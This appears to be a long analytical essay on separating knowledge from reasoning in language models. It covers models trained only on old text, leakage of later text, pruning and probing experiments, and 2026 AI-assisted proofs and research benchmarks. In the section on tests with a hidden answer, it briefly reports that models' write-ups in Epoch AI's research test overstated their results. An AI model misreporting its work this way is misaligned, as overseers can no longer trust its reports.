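In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The text comes from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the 1931 cutoff because earlier works are out of copyright in the United States. They also trained a second model with the same design and the same amount of computation on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages. Differences between the two models should therefore come from the training text.

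Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and numeracy, but worse on factual knowledge. When Levine and colleagues removed the factual questions that would have made no sense to anyone in 1930, the knowledge gap shrank by roughly half.

They suspect that the rest of the gap comes from the subjects that old texts cover and from poor transcription, because the software that turned scanned pages into text made many mistakes. In separate experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Poor transcription should also have held back Talkie's numeracy, so the similar numeracy scores are good evidence that simple number skills do not depend on modern knowledge. These scores are only weak evidence about longer chains of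 reasoning, which are hard for any model of this size and kind.

### How much old wording matters

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a similar model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens of text written between 1700 and 1913. They compared it with other models on grade-school science questions and on HellaSwag, the multiple-choice test about everyday scenes. Guessing would score about 25% on each.

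| Model | Latest training text | Weights (billions) | Easier science | Harder science | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

Talkie does only somewhat better than GPT-2 XL, which has about an eighth as many weights. Part of the reason may be that the questions use modern English. To test this, Luo and colleagues took HellaSwag questions about timeless activities such as cooking and fishing and had a language model rewrite them in older prose. For instance, baking cookies could become baking biscuits at the hearth.

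Removing the modern topics hardly changed the scores, but rewording the questions raised TypewriterLM's score from 36.2% to 40.0% and lowered Qwen3-4B's from 66.2% to 54.0%. The gap between them shrank from 30 points to 14. Each version of the test favours models trained on text in its own style. The rewritten set is also smaller than the set it came from, so some of the change may reflect which questions remained. Still, this test of everyday reasoning seems to measure familiarity with a style of writing to a surprising degree.

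The scoring method also matters, because a model trained only on old text can sound more like the past than a modern model does and still know much less about it. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, reports that the base version of Talkie led every category when the score depended on the probability a model assigned to each possible answer, partly because modern models assign higher probability to modern phrasing. When models had to write answers, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2 on the knowledge questions and the conversational version of Talkie scored 22.6.

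### Learning to program from a few examples

Talkie's training text predates digital computers, so it should contain no programs. Levine and colleagues used this to test whether a model can learn to program from examples alone. They gave models trained on old text, and matching models trained on web text, problems from HumanEval, a set of short exercises in the programming language Python. Each prompt also contained a few other Python functions as examples. A problem counted as solved if at least one of a model's 100 attempts was correct.

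The old-text models improved slowly with size but did far worse than the web-trained ones, which had seen a lot of code. All their correct answers were either one-line programs, such as one that adds two numbers, or small changes to an example. In the most interesting case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving every letter forward five places in the alphabet. Talkie changed a plus sign to a minus sign to produce the decoding function. Levine and colleagues suggest that this shows an understanding of inverse functions.

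The 100 attempts make that hard to judge. If a model has a probability p of succeeding on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^100

If p is only 3%, this is about 95%. A model that copied the example and made small, mostly useless changes could therefore find the right one fairly often. The success rate on single attempts would be better evidence.

It is also unclear how well a person from 1930 would do after seeing a few Python functions with no explanation of the language. The result does show that a model trained on text containing no programs can match another model on basic language and number tasks but lack nearly all of the other model's programming ability.

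### When later text leaks in

Levine and colleagues call models like Talkie free of contamination by construction, but they acknowledge that some later text got through their filters. An earlier version with 7 billion weights had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and New Deal laws. The 13-billion-weight version also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

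Luo and colleagues measured leakage by asking models about 1,744 historical events. Under their looser standard, an answer had to add correct information about the event but did not need the right year. The conversational version of Talkie met this standard on 53.3% of the events before its cutoff and 0.9% (about nine) of the 1,025 events after it. Under the stricter standard, which also required the right year, it passed on 34.5% of the earlier events and none of the later ones.

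These rates probably understate how much later text was in the models' training data. Talkie missed nearly half of the events before 1931, many of which its training text must have covered, so the text could also have covered later events that it missed. Even a small leak can invalidate a test if it contains the answer. For example, one physics textbook from 1950 would spoil an experiment on whether a model can discover relativity.

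Library records are one source of leaks. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to periodicals and collections that the library had dated by the year the series began. Training a model to hold a conversation is another source, because developers often use a modern model to write examples or judge answers. Levine and colleagues used Claude for both. Luo and colleagues instead built TypewriterLM's example answers almost entirely from words in the historical passages.

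Other researchers have trained series of models with different cutoffs. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists several such series, including one with a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. Comparing neighbouring versions could show what a single year's text adds, which is more precise than comparing a model with a 1930 cutoff to one trained on the modern web.

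### Physics from before 1900

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Michael Hla attempted a related experiment with GPT-1900, in a project called Machina Mirabilis. According to the documentation for one version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, Hla began with a model trained only on text from before 1900, since the standard version's training data included some later text. He made five training passes over pre-1900 physics writing, then taught the model to follow instructions, and finally used reinforcement learning aimed at discovery.

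GPT-1900 is poorly suited to making discoveries like Einstein's. In Luo and colleagues' tests, the base model scored 23.9% on the harder science questions, no better than guessing, and the instruction-trained version gave fully correct answers about only 5.6% of the events before its cutoff. If it fails to discover relativity, that is weak evidence about whether a larger model, or one trained on more text, could.

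A success would also need careful interpretation. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes giving a model the observations available before relativity, together with requirements that any theory must meet. The paper suggests that if models can rediscover old theories this way but make no comparable advances today, the remaining theories may be harder or impossible to test. But whoever prepares the test already knows which observations mattered. Choosing them is part of the work, as with the facts that DeepSeek-R1 supplied to smaller models, and a physicist in 1911 had to do it without help.

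Levine and colleagues planned a larger model, at about the level of GPT-3, for the summer of 2026. *Chronologic*, from September, still tested the 13-billion-parameter version of Talkie. Levine and colleagues estimate that over a trillion tokens of old text are available, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would allow a fairer test of discovery, though it would still be far weaker than today's best models.

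### Whether a skill needs more weights or more text

Training experiments can also show what kind of growth helps each ability. The computation needed to train a model is roughly

C = 6 × p × t

where p is the number of weights and t is the number of tokens. With a budget of 6 × 10^18 operations, a developer can train 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens, or 200 million weights on 5 billion. For each budget there is a best balance, at which the model makes the smallest errors.

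Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, asked whether that balance between weights and text is the same for knowledge and reasoning. They used programming to represent reasoning, because reasoning is hard to define. At nine compute budgets, they trained models with between 40 million and 8 billion weights, then found the lowest point of a curve fitted to the errors at each budget. Errors on knowledge questions were lowest with more weights and less text than the usual balance, while errors on code were lowest with fewer weights and more text.

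The training data could have caused this. About 58% of it was rich in facts and only 20% was code, so a model might have needed more text overall to be trained on enough code. Roberts and colleagues therefore varied the share of code from about 11% to over 80%, and the share of factual text from 22% to 85%. As the share of relevant text rose, the best number of weights rose for both skills. But at equal shares, the best number was still higher for knowledge than for code.

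Facts seem harder to compress than procedures. For example, a table of every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries, but the method taught in school needs only the 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying, and it works for numbers of any length. There is no similar rule for working out the birthplaces of 10,000 people.

This is good evidence that factual recall and programming make different demands on a model. It is weaker evidence about reasoning in general, since programming also requires remembering commands and libraries. The experiments that varied the mixture used only the smallest budget, and the researchers labelled whole sources as factual or not, although all kinds of text contain facts. They also measured the probability a model assigned to the correct answer, which is not the same as whether it would solve the problem.

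Shrinking a trained model gives a similar result. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin and colleagues reported in 2023 that removing more than about 30% of a model's weights noticeably harmed its recall of facts from training. Models could lose 60% to 70% of their weights and still largely keep the ability to use what was in the prompt, such as finding an answer in a passage or learning a pattern from examples. Training smaller models from the start had much the same effect. But finding an answer in a passage may be easier than recalling it, and performance on easy tasks tends to decline less when a model's capacity is reduced.

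### Removing weights by loss curvature

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues tried to remove the weights that a model uses mainly for memorized text. Ordinary pruning instead removes weights that seem unimportant overall.

A model's loss is a measure of how badly it predicts text. Once training has brought the loss close to a minimum, changing the weights by a small amount δ in some direction raises it by about

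increase = ½ × h × δ²

where h is the curvature in that direction. High curvature means that even a small change does a lot of harm.

Memorized passages have high curvature individually, because a slight change to certain weights makes the model forget the exact words. But Merullo and colleagues average curvature over many passages, so directions that the model uses for many purposes have high curvature, and those it uses for one passage have low curvature. For example, over 1,000 passages, a direction with a curvature of 1 for every passage averages 1, while a direction with a curvature of 100 for one memorized passage and zero for the rest averages 0.1.

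A model has too many weights to calculate every curvature exactly, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation. They split each table of weights into components and scored each one as λ × μ, where λ is how strongly the loss responds to a pattern in the table's output and μ is the strength of a pattern in its input. They kept the highest-scoring components until their scores made up 60% of the total.

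For example, if the values of λ are 2 and 1 and the values of μ are 3 and 1, the four scores are 6, 3, 2 and 1, which total 12. The largest score is 50% of the total and the largest two together are 75%, so the method keeps two components and deletes two.

They did this in three of the later layers of OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion weights, and tested the model before and after.

| Task | Share of original score kept |
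|---|---|
| Repeating memorized text word for word | 3–16% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

After Merullo and colleagues removed components from the model, it remained good at naming a country's largest city but lost 78% of its accuracy at naming a company's chief executive. Common facts seem to rely less on those components.

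The edit's effect on arithmetic is surprising, because most people would class arithmetic as reasoning. In one question, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original model and correctly found 80 and 160, but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Either the model had memorized many small sums, or it calculates with precise mechanisms that it uses for little else. Merullo and colleagues say they cannot tell which from their results.

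The gap between logic and recall may be smaller than it appears in the table, because guessing can inflate the percentages for logic. In some of the logic tasks, the model has to say whether an expression built from "True" and "False" is true, so guessing gets half the answers right. A model that fell from 60% to 57% on such a task would keep 95% of its score but only 70% of its lead over guessing. The same fall would be much less serious on a trivia test without answer options, where guessing earns almost nothing.

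An example that Merullo and colleagues give of improved logic is also less impressive than it looks, because the edited model made two mistakes that happened to lead to the right answer. The task was to evaluate "False or not (True) and False", which is false. The original model answered "True". The edited model answered "False", but it grouped the terms wrongly and decided that "False or not (True)" is true. Small gains in accuracy after the edit could include other lucky answers like this one.

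The broad pattern is still stronger evidence than most test scores, because the researchers changed the weights and observed the effect. The same deletion removed nearly all the memorized text but barely affected the model's ability to answer from a supplied text. It also did some general harm, raising the model's perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8. The researchers had also picked the layers that worked best for suppressing memorized text, and deletions in other layers might have affected other tasks.

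### Comparing benchmarks layer by layer

Researchers can also observe a model without altering it. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) classes each of 24 benchmarks as mainly knowledge or mainly reasoning, and compares what happens inside a 7-billion-weight Qwen model as it processes their questions.

One of their measures is activation sparsity, the share of values in a layer that are close to zero. Another is the entropy of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words. If a_i is the share of attention that goes to word i, the entropy is

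H = −(a_1 ln a_1 + a_2 ln a_2 + …)

Attention spread evenly over four words has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39. If it all goes to one word, the entropy is zero.

Sparsity in the lower layers differed noticeably between benchmarks, but the differences did not separate knowledge from reasoning, and they depended on how the questions ended. When Wang and colleagues added "Answer:" to the end of every question, the new order of the benchmarks had a correlation of only 0.37 with the original order. This shows that small changes to a prompt can affect comparisons of a model's internals across benchmarks. Wang and colleagues drew no conclusions about knowledge and reasoning from this measure.

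The clearest contrast came from a probe, a simple program that tries to predict the correct option from a layer's activity before the model answers. On two science and medical benchmarks, the probe became more accurate in the middle and later layers of all three models. On a logic benchmark and a math benchmark, its accuracy in two of the three models stayed close to that of always choosing the most common option.

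This is what we would expect if a model retrieves a fact before it starts to write but has to work out a derivation as it writes. But the probe can find a right answer only if the model has one, so the contrast could also mean that the logic and mathematics questions were harder. The contrast is also weaker in Qwen, where the probe beat the baseline by 22 points on the medical benchmark and 18 on the logic one, although the margin on the other science benchmark was 69.

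Wang and colleagues did not remove or alter any layers, and they describe their findings as associations, not causes. They also compared the scores of 16 models and found that asking for a chain of thought raised the average reasoning score in 14 models and the average knowledge score in 9. Larger models improved more consistently in knowledge than in reasoning, as in the profiles by Zhou and colleagues.

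### Is reasoning only stored procedure?

All these experiments treat knowledge and reasoning as different things. A critic could object that a model's reasoning is knowledge too. The argument has three premises.

1. Before a model meets a new problem, the methods it can use are already in its weights or in the prompt.
2. The methods in its weights come from training texts that show how to do things.
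3. Applying a stored method is a use of knowledge.

If so, a model's reasoning would be a use of knowledge, and a model would reason better only because it had stored more procedures. "Superhuman reasoning" would then be another form of superhuman breadth.

#### Evidence that models learn methods from documents

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis and colleagues tested something close to the second premise. For two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, they estimated how much each of five million training documents had affected particular answers. They used influence functions, which approximate how an answer's probability would change if a document had counted for slightly more or less in training. They compared factual questions with simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line.

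Each factual question depended on its own set of documents, and the most influential ones often contained the answer. The most influential documents for mathematical questions hardly ever contained the answer, but the same documents tended to influence many questions of the same type, even when the numbers were different. Many of these documents showed a method, as a formula or a piece of code, that works for any numbers, such as how to find a slope.

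This is fairly strong evidence that the models had learned general methods for these tasks rather than just memorizing answers. The documents were a small sample of the training data, so some answers could have been in the rest. The tasks were also simple enough for one document to show the whole method, which would not be true of a hard research problem.

Later work suggests that models can use more procedures than they recall unaided. Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, built a library of 32 million procedures by dividing the written solutions of reasoning models into small problems and short descriptions of how to solve them. When a model began a new task, they had it describe a similar basic problem, then inserted matching procedures from the library into its chain of thought.

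With many attempts per question, this improved results in mathematics, science and programming by 19.5% on average. The improvement was 8.9% over a version that made just as many attempts without the library, so roughly half of the total came from making more attempts and selecting among them. Models also gained more from these procedures than from ordinary documents. Some procedures may have come from problems very similar to the test questions, which would make them closer to hints than to general methods.

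Talkie's difficulty with Python is consistent with this. Trained without texts that showed how to program, it could do little more than adjust the examples it was given.

#### Procedures differ in how widely they apply

The premises are partly right, but they do not support the conclusion. The second premise is no longer true of all methods, because developers also train models by trial and error, and a model can discover a method that was not in any document it was trained on. The first is true only if "methods" includes every combination of methods. With 100 stored procedures, there are 100^5, or ten billion, ways to apply five in a row. Nearly all are useless for any given problem, so the number of procedures a model has stored does not explain how it finds a useful combination.

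The critic can reply that choosing is also a stored procedure, such as "work backwards from the goal" or "try a simpler case first". That may be so, but these procedures are much more general than the trick of subtracting a multiple of the divisor, which helps with one family of problems. They apply even to unsolved problems in fields that did not exist when the model learned the procedures. People also learn their methods, and nobody concludes that a mathematician who proves a new theorem was only remembering.

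The philosopher Ned Block imagined the opposite extreme in 1981, a machine that converses by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Beckmann and Queloz use it to describe the view that language models only match patterns. Each entry in the table is a procedure that works for exactly one input. Even in a language of 1,000 words, a table of replies to every possible sequence of 20 words would need 10^60 entries. No model can store that many, so all models must rely on procedures that cover many cases, but this doesn't establish how many cases each procedure covers. Beckmann and Queloz argue that the same model contains both compact general rules and crude shortcuts.

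The third premise is therefore harmless. A general procedure can count as knowledge, under the definition of procedural knowledge, and its use can still count as reasoning when it produces something that nobody had stored. For a forecast, the important question is how widely a model's procedures apply, because narrow ones, however many the model has, will fail on a problem unlike any in the training data, while wide ones may succeed.

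The experiments on weights offer a rough way to tell general components from narrow ones. A model uses a component with high average curvature on many different passages, so that component probably supports something general. By that standard, the 7-billion-weight OLMo model used fairly narrow components for arithmetic and broader ones for logic, although Merullo and colleagues warn that a rarely used component could hold something precise and sophisticated.

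The objection is partly right. Where a model's procedures are narrow, better scores on reasoning tests do come from covering more types of problem, and the improvement will not carry over to new types. Chess and music lessons do little to improve other skills, which suggests that human skills are often narrow in the same way. GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games, which is evidence that some current models have broader procedures than Talkie or OLMo, though it may have practised on similar games.

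A researcher could test this more directly by training one model on everything and a second on everything except texts that show a particular method, such as proof by contradiction. The method would be narrow if the second model got worse only at exercises that normally use it, and wide if the model also got worse at finding faults in programs and legal arguments. The same comparison would show what else a model loses, or keeps, when developers filter hazardous material out of its training data.

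## Problems whose answers nobody knew

Training a second model without a particular method, the approach in the last section, is expensive. Giving an existing model a problem that nobody has solved is cheaper, and it rules out one kind of recall because the model cannot have memorized an answer that did not exist. Its training text may still have contained every method it needed.

The RSA factoring records of September 2026 are a clear example. The RSA challenge is to find the two large secret primes whose product is a given number. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that the record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. Eric Lu of Cognition then factored an 862-bit number with the company's Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors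 and ran it on idle machines.

No model could have recalled those primes. But the best published method for finding them, the number field sieve, dates from around 1990. By the standard formula for its running time, an 896-bit number takes roughly seven times as much work as an 829-bit one. The agents handled the extra work with engineering and hardware, which required skill but no new mathematics.

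### When a solved problem looks open

A problem can also seem open because people have forgotten its solution. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and the British mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks them. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems that had been open for decades. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding published papers that contained the solutions.

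People caught the mistake quickly because GPT-5 had pointed to the papers. It would be harder to catch a model that wrote out a published proof from memory without naming a source. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, call this risk "subconscious plagiarism". They ran a system based on Google's Gemini on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open, and got answers to 13. Eight of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature, and the answers to the other five seemed new. Feng and colleagues concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard.

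Even a new proof may not have needed new ideas. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro proved Erdős problem 281, which concerns sets of whole numbers left over after removing regular patterns. A reader of Bloom's site then noticed that combining two decades-old theorems, one of them by Erdős and Harold Davenport, gives a short proof. The model's proof was different, so it was probably not a copy. But anyone who had thought to combine the two theorems could have solved the problem long before.

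### What was new in the 2026 proofs

#### Matrix multiplication

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) in the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying this repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix reduces the total to about n^2.81, because log₂ 7 is about 2.81. By 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. The lowest possible exponent is at least 2, since the product has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. In autumn 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model proved that it is 9/4, or 2.25.

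The proof has two halves, and Maier (2026) describes where each came from in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The first half shows that an exponent of 9/4 is achievable. It builds on Strassen's theory of the asymptotic spectrum of tensors by working out how polynomial multiplication behaves in it. Human researchers soon reproduced the result. Rafael Pass found an independent proof, others extended it to every kind of number system, and Shpilka (2026) wrote it up with an explicit algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Their speed suggests that specialists already had most of the tools but had missed a way of using them.

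There was much less earlier work to build on for the second half, the claim that no method can do better. Earlier results showed only that the number of multiplications must be at least a fixed multiple of n², such as 2.5n², so an exponent of 2 was still possible. The new lower bound is n^(9/4)/2. For n = 10,000, that is 500 million multiplications or divisions, five times the number of entries in the product.

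The proof assumes that a faster method exists and uses it to repeatedly compress networks that check whether all the words in a list are different, until the networks are smaller than another theorem allows. It uses sorting networks, an old tool in computer science, but it also assigns each tensor a "price" that behaves like a distance, and Maier calls this part long and new. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, two outside mathematicians noticed after publication that one step of the proof also answered a question about circuits that had been open since the 1970s.

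The lower bound is strong evidence of derivation, because a model that merely repeated what experts had written would have leaned towards 2.

#### Yang–Mills theory

Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used it for decades without a proof that the quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI submitted such a proof to a committee of five experts, who accepted it in November 2026. The proof settles half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open late that month.

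Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, gave the committee's view of what the model had and had not done. They wrote that a computer can check that a formal proof is valid, but the hard question is whether the theorem proved is the one announced. The theorem OpenAI first offered was a bit too weak to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

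The committee also found that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work behind the construction. The committee's statement does not list that work, so it is unclear how much of the construction was new. When credit is missing, readers who do not know the older papers will attribute their ideas to the model and think it more inventive than it is. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a June 2026 declaration by an international group of mathematicians had already listed missing attribution among the risks of AI to mathematics.

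#### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, would limit how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from a smooth estimate. It is the conjecture that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero) have a real part of exactly 1/2. The weaker "quasi-Riemann hypothesis" requires only that the real parts stay below some fixed number less than 1.

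OpenAI announced a proof of the weaker version on October 6, 2026, and number theorists have since worked through it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts, but this one uses hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it partly relies on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". This is the most specific expert judgement on any of the proofs, and it attributes the novelty to how the ideas were combined.

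Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full hypothesis on November 20. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises his account of how he and Claude found it. Alpöge contributed part of the reasoning by starting from a simpler setting and steering the work towards one in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He says a crucial suggestion near the end came from Claude.

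The proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, the proof checker. The writer Alberto Romero (2026) adds in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages. Until somebody extracts the main ideas, mathematicians cannot compare them with the literature. So although this is the most famous of these results, it gives the least evidence of what the model drew from earlier work.

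One indirect clue comes from August, when Claude improved a known result on how many of the zeros lie where the hypothesis predicts. The mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that he saw no pathway from such approaches to the hypothesis itself. If he was right, the November proof depended on something else.

### Discovery by combining published findings

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed in 1986 that a reader can make a discovery with very little reasoning. In *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, he compared two groups of medical papers that hardly ever cited each other. One group reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump. The other reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers lose their blood supply in the cold, tend to have more viscous blood and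 platelets that clump more easily. Swanson inferred that fish oil might help them. A small trial published in 1989 found that fish oil delayed attacks in people with primary Raynaud's, but not in those whose Raynaud's came from another disease.

The pattern is that A affects B and B affects C, so A may affect C. In the earlier invented example, a specialist who needed one fact from their own field, one from another field and a single step of reasoning would succeed about 18% of the time (0.95 × 0.2 × 0.97). The model would succeed about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), even though it is less reliable than the specialist in the specialist's own field and at the reasoning step.

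That calculation leaves out the work of choosing which facts to combine. A million findings form about 500 billion pairs and, as with stored procedures, nearly all the combinations are useless.

Some of the 2026 mathematics fits Swanson's pattern. In 2016 the computer scientist Henry Yuen proved that the chance of winning many copies of a certain kind of quantum game at once shrinks as the number of copies grows. He left open whether it shrinks exponentially, and an OpenAI model proved that it does. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that the proof starts where his paper stopped and continues with techniques that specialists in two other fields probably know between them. One person would have had to learn all three fields, or ask the right colleagues, to find the proof.

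No mathematician could match the breadth of OpenAI's collection. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, sorts just part of it into 103 families of results, in subjects that include logic, quantum computing and probability. But these proofs also take far more steps than Swanson's inference did. Breadth can explain how a model came to have the right tools together, but not how it built a correct hundred-page argument from them.

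### Tests with a hidden answer

Famous proofs are a poor measure of how often a model succeeds, because people hear mainly about the successes. Researchers can avoid this bias by collecting problems whose answers a few people know but have not published, and reporting the model's result on each one.

*I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes TheoPhysEval, a test created by Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, and his colleagues. They asked other physicists for unpublished findings that would each take a leading expert about a day to work out. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to solve nearly 90% of the 50 problems. When the researchers showed it the human solutions to the rest and asked where it had gone wrong, its replies attributed the mistakes to the human solutions. It had in fact answered 49 correctly. Each correct answer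 took a single prompt and cost less than $3 on average.

In one respect this is better evidence of reasoning than the famous proofs, because the researchers fixed the problems in advance and the model had little room for trial and error. But Raju describes the problems as well-defined calculations. A model could do very well on them by knowing all the standard techniques of theoretical physics and applying them without mistakes.

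Models have done worse when they had to invent the technique. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to devise a method for training AI as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. It scored them by the share of the human method's improvement that they achieved:

share = (model's result − starting result) / (human result − starting result)

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 60, the models would have raised it to 51.5 and 50.2, respectively. The models' write-ups also overstated their results.

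Two newer models had the human method in their training data. They did better but did not fully solve the task, so having the idea was not enough to make it work. Such tests can also quickly become outdated, because once a method is in the training data, a high score no longer shows that a model can invent it.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the unpublished work rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, and these researchers may have been hard to satisfy because they had already answered the questions their own way. Still, the agents failed at the research and not the programming, which fits Epoch AI's finding.

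The AInstein test framework seems to show the opposite. It gives language models the problems behind 1,214 papers from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and lets them propose and refine solutions without looking anything up. The models succeeded on over 70% of the problems but, by a strict standard, rediscovered the published solution less than 19% of the time. So on at least about half of the problems, they succeeded with a different solution. The researchers take this as a sign of genuine problem-solving, since a model that had memorized the papers would have given the published solutions.

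Much of the contrast with Epoch AI's test comes from how each test defines success. The models in Epoch AI's test had to produce a method that worked. In AInstein, another language model judges whether a proposal addresses the problem. Twenty experts checked these judgements in a blind study, but a proposal can look sound to an expert and still fail when somebody tries it.

AInstein's models handled familiar kinds of method well but failed when the solution depended on an analogy from another field. This counts against the view that a model with broad knowledge will automatically make discoveries like Swanson's. The models were trained on text from all fields, so they may well have stored the relevant idea but not recognised that it applied.

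### How much search went into the proofs

A proof that passes a checker is valid no matter how many attempts failed before it. The number of failures still matters for judging how well a model reasons, because a model that is weaker at reasoning can match a stronger one by making more attempts.

According to Anthropic, Claude's August result on the zeros of the zeta function began when a staff member who was not a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. If each idea had independently had even a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of all 650 failing would have been less than 4%. In a second attempt, about 60 copies of Claude worked for a day and a half and found the improved bound. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens, about as much text as 200 long books.

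OpenAI used far more search on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Its model proved that solutions in three dimensions can break down in finite time, which was another Millennium Prize question. The Next Web reports that about 10,000 agents reached the result in 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, they worked 880,000 hours in total, equal to 440 years of full-time work for one person. noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work* adds that the agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, so they did not have to rely on memory for published techniques. OpenAI had started the effort after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. Such a rumour is a hint, because people who know a problem is solvable are less likely to give up on it.

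However, search on this scale cannot replace reasoning. A proof with 100 steps and ten plausible choices at each step has 10^100 possible paths. The 10,000 agents could try only a tiny fraction of them, so they must have chosen their steps far better than chance.

A checker makes such choices much more productive. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes a 1,000-step proof without an error only 0.004% of the time. If a checker tests every step and the model retries the wrong ones, it finishes after attempting about 1,010 steps in total. This may partly explain why models have done better at proving theorems than at inventing training methods, where each check is a slow and expensive experiment. Without a checker, errors can go unnoticed, as they did in OpenAI's own collection. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the collection's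 722 papers came with Lean code. OpenAI has withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

Models can also check their work without a proof checker. Anthropic published an account, based on the logs, of a 54-hour session in which Claude directed copies of itself working on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude told them to test their arguments on a similar function for which the hypothesis is known to be false. An argument that also "proves" the hypothesis for that function must contain a mistake. Number theorists use the same precaution, so Claude probably learned it from them, but it applies to any attempted proof, including ones nobody has thought of yet. It is therefore a wide procedure in the last section's sense.

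Because reporting is selective, a list of 722 papers doesn't show how many problems the model tried and failed to solve. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, reported their failures, and their system found seemingly new solutions to 5 of 700 problems (0.7%). OpenAI's model is far stronger, but its success rate could still be low. Selection can also distort our view of how models succeed. The first problems that models solve are probably those that existing ideas can solve, so it is not surprising that experts find mostly existing ideas in the proofs.

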